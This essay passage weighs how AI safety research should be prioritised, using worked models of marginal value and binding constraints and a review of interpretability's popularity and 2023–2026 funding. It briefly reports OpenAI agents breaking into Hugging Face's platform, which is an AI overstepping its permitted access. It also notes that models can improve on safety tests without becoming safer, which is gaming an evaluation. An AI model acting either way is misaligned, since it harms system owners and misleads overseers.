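Researchers face opportunity costs even when funding is plentiful. Segerie mentioned funding constraints and opportunity costs together in the reply, but wrote elsewhere in the same post that opportunity costs "can be huge (especially for researchers working in big labs)", and the big AI companies are the employers with the most money. A company could pay for every project its researchers proposed, and each researcher's time would still be limited. More money can also raise the opportunity cost of existing work. If a new grant gives our researcher the option of a fourth project worth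 14, the opportunity cost of the unchanged 10-unit project rises from 8 to 14.

The philosopher Endre Begby argues that lines of inquiry also compete within a single mind, because they make conflicting demands on limited cognitive resources. He suggests judging people partly by how they manage several at once, whereas philosophers usually assume that whether a belief is justified depends only on how it relates to the evidence. Even a lone researcher with unlimited funding would have to choose which part of a model to think about first.

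An argument from opportunity cost is therefore only as strong as its estimate of the alternative. Segerie named alternatives including technical work that would make regulation enforceable, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, research on inputs that make models misbehave, and public education. Segerie thought that two popular educators, AI Explained and Rob Miles, had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. But Segerie examined interpretability at length and, as the post acknowledged, did not argue much for the alternatives.

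### The value of one more researcher

Someone choosing between fields needs to know the marginal value of each, meaning what one more researcher would add. This can be very different from the average value, which is everything the field achieves divided by the number of people in it. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals usually find fewer that are as good.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a common way to estimate marginal value. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good, and it credits the original version to the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. The framework goes by the names of its three factors, importance, tractability and neglectedness (80,000 Hours says "scale" and "solvability" for the first two). Each is a ratio:

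- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved;
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ one extra person or dollar.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, and that a 1% increase in staff solves a further 0.1% of it. If 50 people work on the problem, one more is a 2% increase, so that person does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If 500 people already work on it and the other figures are unchanged, the next person does 0.2 units.

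The product is true by definition, so it can't show that an additional researcher achieves less in a crowded field. That follows only if tractability stays the same as the field grows. If every 1% increase in staff solves the same additional share of the problem, whether the field has 20 people or 2,000, then total progress rises with the logarithm of the number of people. Each doubling of the field then adds the same amount of progress, and the marginal value of a researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish this way.

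### Two fields and a hundred researchers

Suppose a large field has 80 researchers and a small one has 20. With x researchers, the large field produces 3·ln(x) units of good and the small one produces 2·ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. At equal size, the large field would produce 50% more good than the small one, so it is more important. It has also produced more than twice as much good so far, 13.1 units compared with 6.0.

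The marginal value of a researcher is the slope of the curve. For 3·ln(x) the slope is 3/x, so the next researcher adds about 3/80 = 0.0375 to the large field. The next researcher in the small field adds about 2/20 = 0.1, or 2.7 times as much, even though the large field is more important.

People should move until the two slopes are equal. Setting 3/x equal to 2/(100 − x) gives x = 60, so the best split is 60 to 40.

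| Researchers in the large and small fields | Total yield | Next researcher adds to the large field | Next researcher adds to the small field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 19.14 | 0.0375 | 0.100 |
| 70 and 30 | 19.55 | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| 60 and 40 | 19.66 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 50 and 50 | 19.56 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

Moving 20 people raises the total by only 2.7%, but returns diminish so steeply in this example that matching that increase by hiring would take 11 more researchers, divided between the fields in the old proportions. Average output per researcher would be a bad guide to when to stop moving people. At the best split, the large field still produces more per researcher (0.205 against 0.184), so anyone comparing the averages would mistakenly move people back to it.

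The conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the small field's value precisely. The next researcher does more good there as long as that field's multiplier, which is 2 in the example, is above 0.75, a quarter of the large field's. This is much easier to judge than whether the multiplier is 1.8 or 2.2.

### Where the logarithm is doubtful

*Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Another critique, *Evaluation Frameworks*, points out that the framework's three factors are only a proxy for marginal impact, which is what people want to know. Both criticisms have some force when the framework is used to compare research.

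A field may have few researchers because there is little hope of progress. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which is behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a few institutes are trying to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. In the two-field example, if the small field's multiplier is really 0.5, the next researcher adds only 0.025 there and should join the large field instead. Having few researchers counts in a field's favour only when others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people who would benefit.

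Some work also yields little until enough people do it. As the workshop exercise on Nanda's list showed, establishing that a model has no dangerous abilities requires a nearly complete explanation of it, so half an explanation provides less than half the assurance. Suppose the small field yields nothing until it has 30 researchers, and 2·ln(x) from then on. One person who joins the existing 20 adds nothing and would do better in the large field. Ten people who arrive together add 6.8 units, or 0.68 each. A funder who can hire ten people at once could achieve this gain, but one person choosing a career alone could not. 80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. It doubts that even very small areas have increasing returns, because the first people to explore an area learn so much about whether it is promising.

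Separate curves also assume that the fields do not affect each other. If people who test models use tools that interpretability researchers build, adding an interpretability researcher also makes the testers more productive, and the curve for interpretability alone leaves out this benefit.

Deciding what counts as a field is also difficult. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, so malaria looks more pressing than global health. Any research topic can look neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Interpretability as a whole may be crowded even though nobody is studying one kind of memory in one kind of model.

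The estimates are also rough. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only if their scores differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference. The framework was designed to compare problems as different as malaria and nuclear war, and a difference of 2.7 times between two kinds of safety research would be well inside its margin of error. People who know both kinds of research may be able to compare them more precisely, but they would need to draw on that knowledge and not just the formula.

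### Was interpretability crowded?

Segerie believed that too many newcomers were going into interpretability, and gave figures in 2023 to support this. At the end of that year's course at ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart, a research organisation, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other subjects. Segerie also reported that at the end of the last three ML4Good training camps, all the students took an interest in interpretability first. Segerie admitted having sent too many people into the field, but was less confident that too many senior researchers were going into it.

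The ARENA figure is more striking than the hackathon figure, but its flaw is more obvious. Students tend to do their final project on something they have just learned, and ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) had just taught these students for several weeks. Its main subjects included mechanistic interpretability and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it), but it did not list testing models for dangerous abilities or overseeing them as subjects. The hackathon figure shows what people will spend a weekend on, which may have little to do with the jobs they later take.

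Even if Segerie's figures on student projects were perfect, they would not show whether interpretability was overcrowded, because they cover only newcomers. If returns are logarithmic, the best division of people matches the ratio of the fields' multipliers, which is why multipliers of 3 and 2 gave a 60–40 split. A whole field with 14 people in interpretability for every 2 elsewhere would be well balanced only if interpretability had seven times the multiplier of everything else combined, and few people would defend that. But 16 projects are a small addition to the field. If interpretability had too few people at the time, it could have been right for nearly all the newcomers to go there. Judging whether it was overcrowded also requires knowing who was already working there and what one more person could do.

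The figures are also old. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in its winter 2025 cohort and increased the shares of evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and of oversight and control. People who run such a programme have to compare research directions to do this, even if nobody writes the comparison down.

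Interpretability remains popular at ARENA. In early 2026, 15 of 29 participants named it as their favourite part of the course. It was the favourite again in the cohort that finished in June 2026, but with 9 votes out of 26, one more than reinforcement learning. The drop is small enough to be chance. These figures count favourite topics rather than projects, so they can't be compared with the 14 out of 16. One participant asked whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were shifting. By then, the programme had added material on controlling AI systems and on alignment more broadly.

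Counts of researchers are rough. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people were using lightweight interpretability tools on concrete safety problems. A companion page on white-box safety lists 33 papers on more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 9 on extracting information a model has learned but may not output. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says that its compilers are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. Their figures suggest that interpretability work is spread over several aims, but they can't show whether the last person to join any of them should have worked on something else.

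Interpretability looks crowded if one counts papers but almost abandoned if one counts grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, shows that papers matching terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. It records only about a million dollars in grants for the subject. The most likely explanation is that AI companies and universities pay most of the researchers directly, so grant totals leave out their funding. 80,000 Hours recommends measuring neglectedness by whichever kind of resource is most plentiful, which here would mean counting people or papers.

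### The argument from scarcity

Segerie did not set out a formal argument that researchers need a theory of impact, but the remarks about limited resources suggest one:

1. Resources for AI safety research are limited.
2. Projects compete for those resources.
3. Choosing well between competing projects requires comparing their expected effects.
4. Comparing expected effects requires a theory of impact for each project.
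5. So researchers should have an explicit theory of impact.

Resources for AI safety research are limited. Even with unlimited money, working hours would be limited. The scarcest resource has changed as the field has grown.

It is less clear whether projects compete with one another. They do compete for places at MATS. For the winter 2025 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked for a combined 223 fellows and the programme supported about 80, so each place given to interpretability was unavailable to oversight. But researchers are not as interchangeable as places. According to *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the fellowship's applications, selection for empirical interpretability gives heavy weight to mathematics, while selection for control and oversight gives more weight to software engineering and soft skills. A mathematician who moves from interpretability to control will therefore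 not immediately be as capable as the average control researcher.

The real alternative to a project is therefore whatever the particular researcher would otherwise do. In the two-field example, a researcher who would be more than 2.7 times as productive in the large field as in the small one should stay in the large one, even though it is crowded. Differences of that size are plausible, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. And if a mathematician who loves studying how models work internally would otherwise go into finance, hiring them for interpretability takes nothing from the rest of AI safety. Segerie allowed for this, advising junior researchers to do something else unless interpretability was their strong comparative advantage.

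Comparative advantage means being better at one job *relative to another* than one's colleagues are. Suppose one researcher would produce 6 units in interpretability or 5 in evaluations, and a colleague would produce 4 or 1. The first researcher is better at both jobs, but if the first works in interpretability and the colleague in evaluations, they produce 7 units between them. If they swap, they produce 9. Someone who considers only their own abilities would miss this. In a popular job, an almost equally good applicant might otherwise have taken the post. If so, the successful applicant adds only the difference between them, plus whatever the unsuccessful one goes on to do.

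If choosing well means doing the most expected good, the premise that good choices require comparing expected effects is close to a definition. But making the comparison also has an opportunity cost. In the table, moving from an 80/20 split to 70/30 raises the total by 0.41, while moving from there to 60/40 adds only 0.11. If finding that last improvement required all hundred researchers to spend 3% of their year debating priorities, the lost work would lower the total by about 0.15, more than the improvement would add. Researchers should notice gross imbalances but not spend time debating slight ones. A funder or programme head can also make the comparison once on behalf of many people, which reduces the time spent per person.

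### Choosing by record, taste or feedback

The weakest premise may be that people need a theory of impact to compare effects. They often choose well without any account of the causes. An investor can back a founder whose last three companies succeeded without knowing why they did. 80,000 Hours accepts this kind of reasoning about medical research, where nobody can prove in advance that a given programme will work, but the area has a strong record. A safety researcher might likewise trust a mentor whose hunches have often led to useful results, or pursue whichever method keeps improving on a measurable task.

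Judging research by its record works best when people can observe the results they care about, as doctors can when they count deaths. AI safety research aims mostly to prevent an event that has not happened, so its record consists of things like papers, citations, and tools that engineers adopted. Anyone who treats these as evidence of reduced risk has to believe that they lead to it. That belief is a theory of impact, though a short one that a funder could hold about a whole field. So somebody needs a reason to think that the record, research taste or feedback is connected to safety, but not every project needs its own step-by-step account of how it reduces risk.

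The best argument against relying on taste is that people get much of it from those around them. Brookings' *Researching for impact* gives an example from global health. Doctors were trying to save newborns by keeping them warm with simple methods, such as space heaters and rubbing them with oil. A research team could have helped them monitor and improve this work. But a study of clever financial incentives that reduced newborn deaths by 5% would be much easier to publish in a leading journal, because it would interest the team's peers more. A researcher who had learned from those peers what to admire would sincerely find the incentives more exciting.

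Segerie recalled entering interpretability in a similar way, "without asking too many questions", because it offered a use for a background in mathematics and machine learning. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show that the choice was wrong, since fashions sometimes form around good ideas. But a taste acquired from the crowd isn't independent evidence that the crowd has chosen well, and a researcher who relies on it will tend to follow others into fields where the marginal value of more work is already falling. Experiments offer some protection, since a fashionable method can still fail. They protect much less against choosing a fashionable *task* on which the method then succeeds.

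None of this shows that anyone must write the theory down. A researcher could compare two directions privately, judge both correctly and switch to the better one, and writing the comparison down would not improve that decision. 80,000 Hours sees advantages in explicit analysis because it forces people to state their assumptions and lets others criticise them. But it also warns that an incomplete model can mislead people who would have done better with common sense, and it admits that its own reasons for trading one measure of importance against another are "hard to make explicit". The argument from scarcity needs a further premise to show that the theory must be explicit, for example that private comparisons are usually worse than written ones, or that somebody other than the researcher has to check them.

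Writing down a theory of impact for one's own project might not do much to keep researchers from following fashion either. A student at ARENA in 2023 could have copied a respectable theory of impact for interpretability from Nanda's list. Writing a second theory, for the best alternative project, would have been harder and probably more useful.

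## Which resources are scarce, from 2023 to 2026

Segerie's reply to Nanda in August 2023 concerned a world "where we are funding constrained". The field's largest funder now expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in a year as it did in 2024, and reports that its main shortage is staff. If Segerie's argument depended on a shortage of money, it may no longer hold. But a field can be short of many things at once, and working out which shortage matters requires some economics.

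### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A binding constraint is the resource whose shortage most limits progress at a given time. The shadow price of a resource is how much more good people could do with one extra unit of it, used as well as possible. When people already have more of a resource than they can use, its shadow price is zero, even if it was expensive.

Suppose a funder employs one grantmaker, who spends 2,000 hours a year finding and assessing projects, and has plenty of applicants for both large and small grants. A large grant costs $10 million, takes 100 hours to assess and does 10 units of good. A small grant costs $100,000, takes 20 hours and does 0.3 units. The small grant does three times as much good per dollar, but the large one does nearly seven times as much per hour of the grantmaker's time, so the best mix depends on the budget.

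| Budget | Best use | Good done | Another $1 million adds | Another 100 hours adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 50 small grants | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| $105 million | 10 large and 50 small grants | 115 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| $300 million | 20 large grants | 200 | 0 | 10 |

With $5 million, the funder runs out of money while the grantmaker still has half the year left. If the budget is $300 million, the grantmaker runs out of time after 20 large grants, leaving $100 million unspent. More money would then do no additional good, and the funder makes no small grants, even though they still do the most good per dollar.

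A project needs several things at once, so relieving one shortage exposes the next. If the richer funder hired more grantmakers, it might find that only 25 teams in the world could use $10 million well, and the shortage of teams would then limit how much it could fund. Money can also eventually ease the other shortages by paying for training or better salaries, so the zero in the last row applies only until the hiring is done.

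### The shortage of 2023

The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended the FTX Future Fund, a charity that had given money on a scale new to the field. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the fund's grants at $132 million, about $32 million of it for AI safety. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly gave individuals and new groups between $10,000 and $150,000, appealed to donors because it was unusually short of money.

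The sums given in 2023 look small now. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave out $33 million that year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated survey of who gives what. Segerie's premise was a fair description of the field at the time, especially for anyone not already working at a large AI company.

### What funders have committed

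Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. In September 2026 it reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (training people and helping them enter the field). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and its commitments in August alone slightly exceeded those for all of 2025.

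The 13 funders' entries in Manifund's table add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives it to another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, so a change in its plans would matter more than anything the smaller funders did.

The biggest single grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on the theory of alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend) and on rigorous experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and on how much computing the work needs. The funder was evidently willing to pay more if Resolution could hire enough people and needed the computing.

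Resolution gives two reasons for betting on theory and automation now. The first is that AI systems have recently become good enough to make real progress on theoretical problems, and theory offers more ways to check an answer against the truth than experiments that aim to raise a score. A computer can often verify a proof, whereas a model's rising score on a safety test may mean only that the model has got better at the test. The second is that funders can now pay for something this ambitious. The available funding explains the timing of the grant but is not evidence that the research will succeed, and Resolution says it may instead find obstacles that show why alignment is hard.

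The Alignment Project, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), spreads a smaller sum more widely. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, governments, companies and charities have put in £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects. The institute cut the list to 101 by judging relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team, among other things, and then funded more than half of those, so the overall success rate of about one in thirteen is weak evidence of a severe shortage of money. Its staff also helped the shortlisted applicants improve their theories of change, plans and budgets, which takes time that more money would not immediately supply.

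### Pledges and forecasts

The largest figures in recent discussions of safety funding are for money that nobody has yet given to a safety project. Money is committed if it has a recipient, pledged if its owner has promised to give it away (usually without naming a recipient), and expected if it exists only in a forecast.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued at $112 billion at the listing price. The promises are not legally binding. Many employees also plan to give, but they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

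In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic separately promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the 5% at $100 billion, assuming the company was worth $2 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, the 5% would be worth $75 billion.

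Little of this may reach outside safety researchers. Anthropic pays for safety and interpretability research from its own budget because that work also has commercial value, and it wants the fund to do other things, such as make large donations to nonprofits or help workers displaced by AI. Olson put the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. The foundation has a programme that covers the safety of AI models, but in November 2026 Manifund could find only three named staff and no published list of grants.

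| Status | Examples | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025; $108 million for Resolution | The recipients spend it |
| Committed with conditions | $52 million more for Resolution | Resolution hires people and needs the computing |
| Pledged | $112 billion from Anthropic's founders; $75 billion in its fund | The owners give the shares away and choose AI safety over other causes |
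| Expected | $37 billion to $40 billion a year for all causes | Share prices hold up and the new millionaires turn out to be generous |

The lower figure in the last row comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, and Pollard calls it "napkin math". The higher one comes from Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and so far only Anthropic has done so. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that AI safety had received less than $5 billion in philanthropy in total by mid-2026, and suggests that the field could soon get that much every year. For that to happen, about one new dollar in seven would have to go to AI safety, and global health and animal welfare charities are seeking money from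 the same donors.

### If AI share prices fall

Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote a list of questions for an October 2026 meeting on safety strategy and collected comments from about five people who knew the subject. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent had asked Anthropic's model Claude, which estimated 10%, but the respondent would have guessed higher. Another suggested asking AI systems for proper forecasts, saying they now forecast better than people.

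An 80% fall would reduce the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, still more than four times everything philanthropists have ever spent on AI safety. The fall might instead harm this year's research through established donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who finances most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Chen suspects that these donors also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, safety funders might have to cut back at the same time, just after encouraging the groups they support to expand.

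One respondent wondered whether this would matter, since funding might be worth much less after a crash. A crash would probably mean that AI was progressing more slowly, which would leave more time to prepare and make each month of work less urgent. But if most of the money vanished and the researchers remained, each remaining dollar could pay for better projects than the last dollar does today. A donor who wants to insure the field against a crash could hold part of their money outside technology shares, though they would then do less while AI is moving fastest.

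Dependence on AI wealth also affects who can criticise AI companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in 2026, Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, helped investigate. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Some funders are trying to guard against this dependence. Manifund notes that the Astralis Foundation accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving by default donates its equity in the AI companies it invests in to a malaria charity. Money from donors with no stake in the industry may therefore stay scarce even if funding overall becomes plentiful.

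### Researchers and mentors

In 2023, founders were mostly looking for funders, but Coefficient Giving thinks the field now has "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". It encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries. It also gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to start an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety, approving the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) advertises for founders, offering from $200,000 for an idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow.

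Money helps recruit researchers, but only up to a point. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, but it still can't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff. That equity is worth more whenever the companies rise in value, so the boom that enriches safety donors also makes the researchers they want to fund more expensive to hire.

The evidence about mentors is less clear. Prospective mentors at MATS asked for far more fellows than it could support, so willingness to mentor was clearly not the limit. Good mentors may still be scarce, since anyone can ask for a fellow. Grantmaking has a similar shortage. Muehlhauser (2026) explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced people to manage them. Experience takes years to acquire,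 so money relieves this shortage slowly.

### Grantmakers' attention

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (March 2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. If they hand out the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, each will have to place $31 million to $62 million on average. Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking teams, likewise expected a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year. He wrote that hiring one fewer person usually leaves that money unspent for another year.

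Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and a job advertisement is likely to stress how badly the employer needs people. A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker could name five organisations on the spot that could each use another $10 million, among them Apollo Research and MATS. The commenter was puzzled that a large funder would need so many more staff to find good uses for money if a part-timer could do it in a month or two.

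Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good group might still lack money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from anyone else is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from its other grants.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and the staff can't reassess every group every few months.
- It is waiting for the staff to consider a larger grant.

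Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. The first is a shortage of other funders, and the second is an ordinary opportunity cost that more grantmakers would not remove. Muehlhauser's better argument is that his team has moved from judging applications to designing new organisations and finding people to found them, which takes far more hours per dollar. The team closed one of its calls for applications to make the switch.

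*Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a post by a grantmaker, says that a new colleague usually opens up an area of research that nobody was covering, rather than slightly improving grant choices in areas already covered. If so, the value of adding another grantmaker falls slowly as funders hire more of them. The shortage of grantmakers can also limit who may apply for funding. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a $12 million programme that considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because its capacity to evaluate candidates is limited.

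### Why small applicants may still be short of money

The funder with $300 million in the earlier example turned away every small applicant, because the time spent on a $100,000 grant could have gone to a $10 million one. Small applicants seem to be losing funding in practice too. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy, so small applicants can lose grants for reasons other than a shortage of money.

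The clearest figures come from grantmaking.ai, a new scheme that gave away $1 million in 2026. According to Manifund, which hosts it, 581 projects applied, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received an average of about $30,000 each. Funding the other 58 endorsed projects at that average would have taken another $1.8 million, roughly 1% of Resolution's grant. Those projects had already been reviewed, so money was the binding constraint.

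This gap may be closing. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety work, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, and it decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. In September, Coefficient Giving transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot, along with money to run it. A large funder like the one in the earlier example can therefore fund small grants without using its own grantmakers' hours, provided that it trusts somebody else to choose them.

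### Computing, access and time

Money can mostly solve the shortage of computing power. Coefficient Giving pays for larger computing budgets, and some companies give computing away. Thinking Machines Lab offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. None of this would let a nonprofit train its own leading model, and Resolution says it plans no large training runs.

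Outsiders can't simply buy access to the leading companies' unreleased models and internal records. Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI brought Redwood in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying to create access by offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies. The prize can make inspections more attractive, but the companies would still have to agree to them. A researcher at an AI company already has this access, which makes their time particularly hard to replace.

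The time left before more dangerous systems arrive may be the scarcest resource, and funders can do little to extend it. Coefficient Giving thinks AI able to transform society could arrive within the next few years. It argues that money received now is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need months to hire and plan. This is why it has cut steps from its approval process and why Resolution got its answer in six weeks. A funder that investigates less will make more mistakes, but even a perfect decision is useless if it comes too late.

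A short deadline also changes which research looks good. Even a brilliant ten-year project has little value if the decisive systems arrive in three years, unless AI can do most of the work much faster.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI can do much of a researcher's work, labour should become plentiful. Suppose each project in a research group needs 900 hours of labour, such as coding and running experiments, and 100 hours of judgement, meaning choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer. The group has 9,000 hours of labour and 2,000 hours of judgement a year. It can finish ten projects a year, because labour runs out first, and half of its judgement goes unused.

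AI systems now multiply the group's labour by ten. The group has enough labour for 100 projects but enough judgement for only 20, so its output rises from ten projects to 20. More labour would not increase output further, but another 100 hours of judgement would allow one more project. If checking AI-written results also takes longer, so that each project needs 200 hours of judgement, the group can complete only ten projects, as it did before the labour increased.

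Whether judgement stays scarce depends on how easily people can check the work. Resolution's bet on theory makes sense here because a computer can check a proof without using anyone's judgement. But it cannot so easily tell whether the theorem is about the right thing. A proof that a simplified AI system will behave well is useless if real systems lack a property it assumes, and somebody has to notice that they lack it. AI may take over some of this judgement too, in which case the example would underestimate the gain.

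Writing a plausible proposal used to take effort, which limited how many a grantmaker had to read. AI has removed most of that limit, and one funder, Project Tailwind, already automatically rejects applications that appear to be AI-generated.

Automation could also make money scarce again. Today a safety group with an extra $10 million has to find people to hire, but if AI systems can do useful research under supervision, the group can spend much of that money on computing straight away. Resolution plans to spend part of its money this way, and part of the conditional $52 million depends on its computing needs. With such systems, a few people with excellent judgement could use almost any budget, and the field might be short of funds even at a billion dollars a year.

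### What survives of the argument from scarcity

Segerie's claim that the field is short of funds is no longer true overall, though it is still true of many small applicants. Even a funder with plenty of money gives up other uses of that money when it makes a grant. Coefficient Giving also supports global health, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its commitments there at $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion for an expanded malaria programme. Money granted to weak safety research could therefore have bought bednets instead, even if every good safety project is already funded.

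The claim about people holds up better, and critics of interpretability now make it without mentioning money. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, praised researchers who had taken risks on ambitious safety work despite job and funding incentives, even when the work failed. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because of what the people who worked on it could otherwise have done. He didn't estimate what that would have been, and Segerie's case had the same gap. Still, this is the right kind of objection for 2026, when a funder can replace a wasted million dollars more easily than a good researcher can get back three years.

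How much a project needs a theory of impact should therefore depend on which resources it uses. A student who wants $10,000 to spend a summer on an odd idea needs less justification than in 2023, and the time a grantmaker spends reading a detailed one could be worth more than the grant. An experienced researcher who has access to a leading company's models and could work on any of several urgent problems has more reason than before to compare those problems.

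## Research whose uses could not be foreseen

Richard Ngo thinks that comparing projects by their expected uses can hold research back. In a 2023 comment on Segerie's post, Ngo called this "very much the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research", because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Ngo asked readers to picture someone describing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical use.

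Ngo went further in December 2025, commenting on a decision by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to tie its projects more closely to practical tasks. Ngo objected to talk of theories of change, comparative advantage and work that becomes useful within ten years, and expected such talk to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Ngo's version of the claim, which Ngo called provocative, was that "it's nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" for the most important breakthroughs in advance. To identify one, Newton and Darwin would have had to predict how mechanics and evolution would change the world before working out either theory.

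### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most valuable discoveries had uses that nobody could have stated beforehand.
2. If people must state a use before they start, they will make fewer of these discoveries.
3. AI safety needs discoveries of this kind.
4. So the field should not demand a theory of impact for every project.

Ngo's claim goes further than Nanda's remark in the longlist. Nanda presumed that understanding would be useful and so saw little point in asking how. Ngo thinks that asking how makes researchers less likely to gain that understanding.

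A demand for stated uses could do this by leading funders to reject good proposals. It could also change what researchers think about, so that they never write the proposals, and a more generous funder would not fix that. Ngo worried mostly about this second effect, and mentioned the "sense of scarcity and tension" that Newton would have felt if he had considered only plans that might work within ten years.

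### The classic defences of basic research

Basic research aims at understanding rather than a particular application. Its defenders made versions of Ngo's argument long before people worried about AI.

Flexner (1939), in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman named the radio pioneer Marconi, and Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the equations of electromagnetism in 1865, and in 1887 and 1888 Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves they implied. Neither man had a practical objective. Flexner also anticipated Ngo's point about researchers' thinking when he wrote of the physicist Michael Faraday that any suspicion of utility "would have restricted his restless curiosity".

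Flexner admitted that free inquiry would waste money and support some harmless cranks, but he thought the satisfaction that science, music and art bring justified them, useful or not. A funder whose only aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe can't rely on that justification, and has to ask whether the useful discoveries are worth the waste.

Vannevar Bush, who led American war research, wrote in a 1945 report to the president that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends" (*Science, the Endless Frontier*, republished by the US National Science Foundation [NSF], 2023). He thought it statistically certain that some fraction of it would lead to highly useful discoveries, though nobody could accurately predict the results of any one investigation. So a funder can have a good reason to support a hundred projects without a separate reason for each. But Bush didn't say how large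 the fraction is, and a funder with other uses for the money needs to know that.

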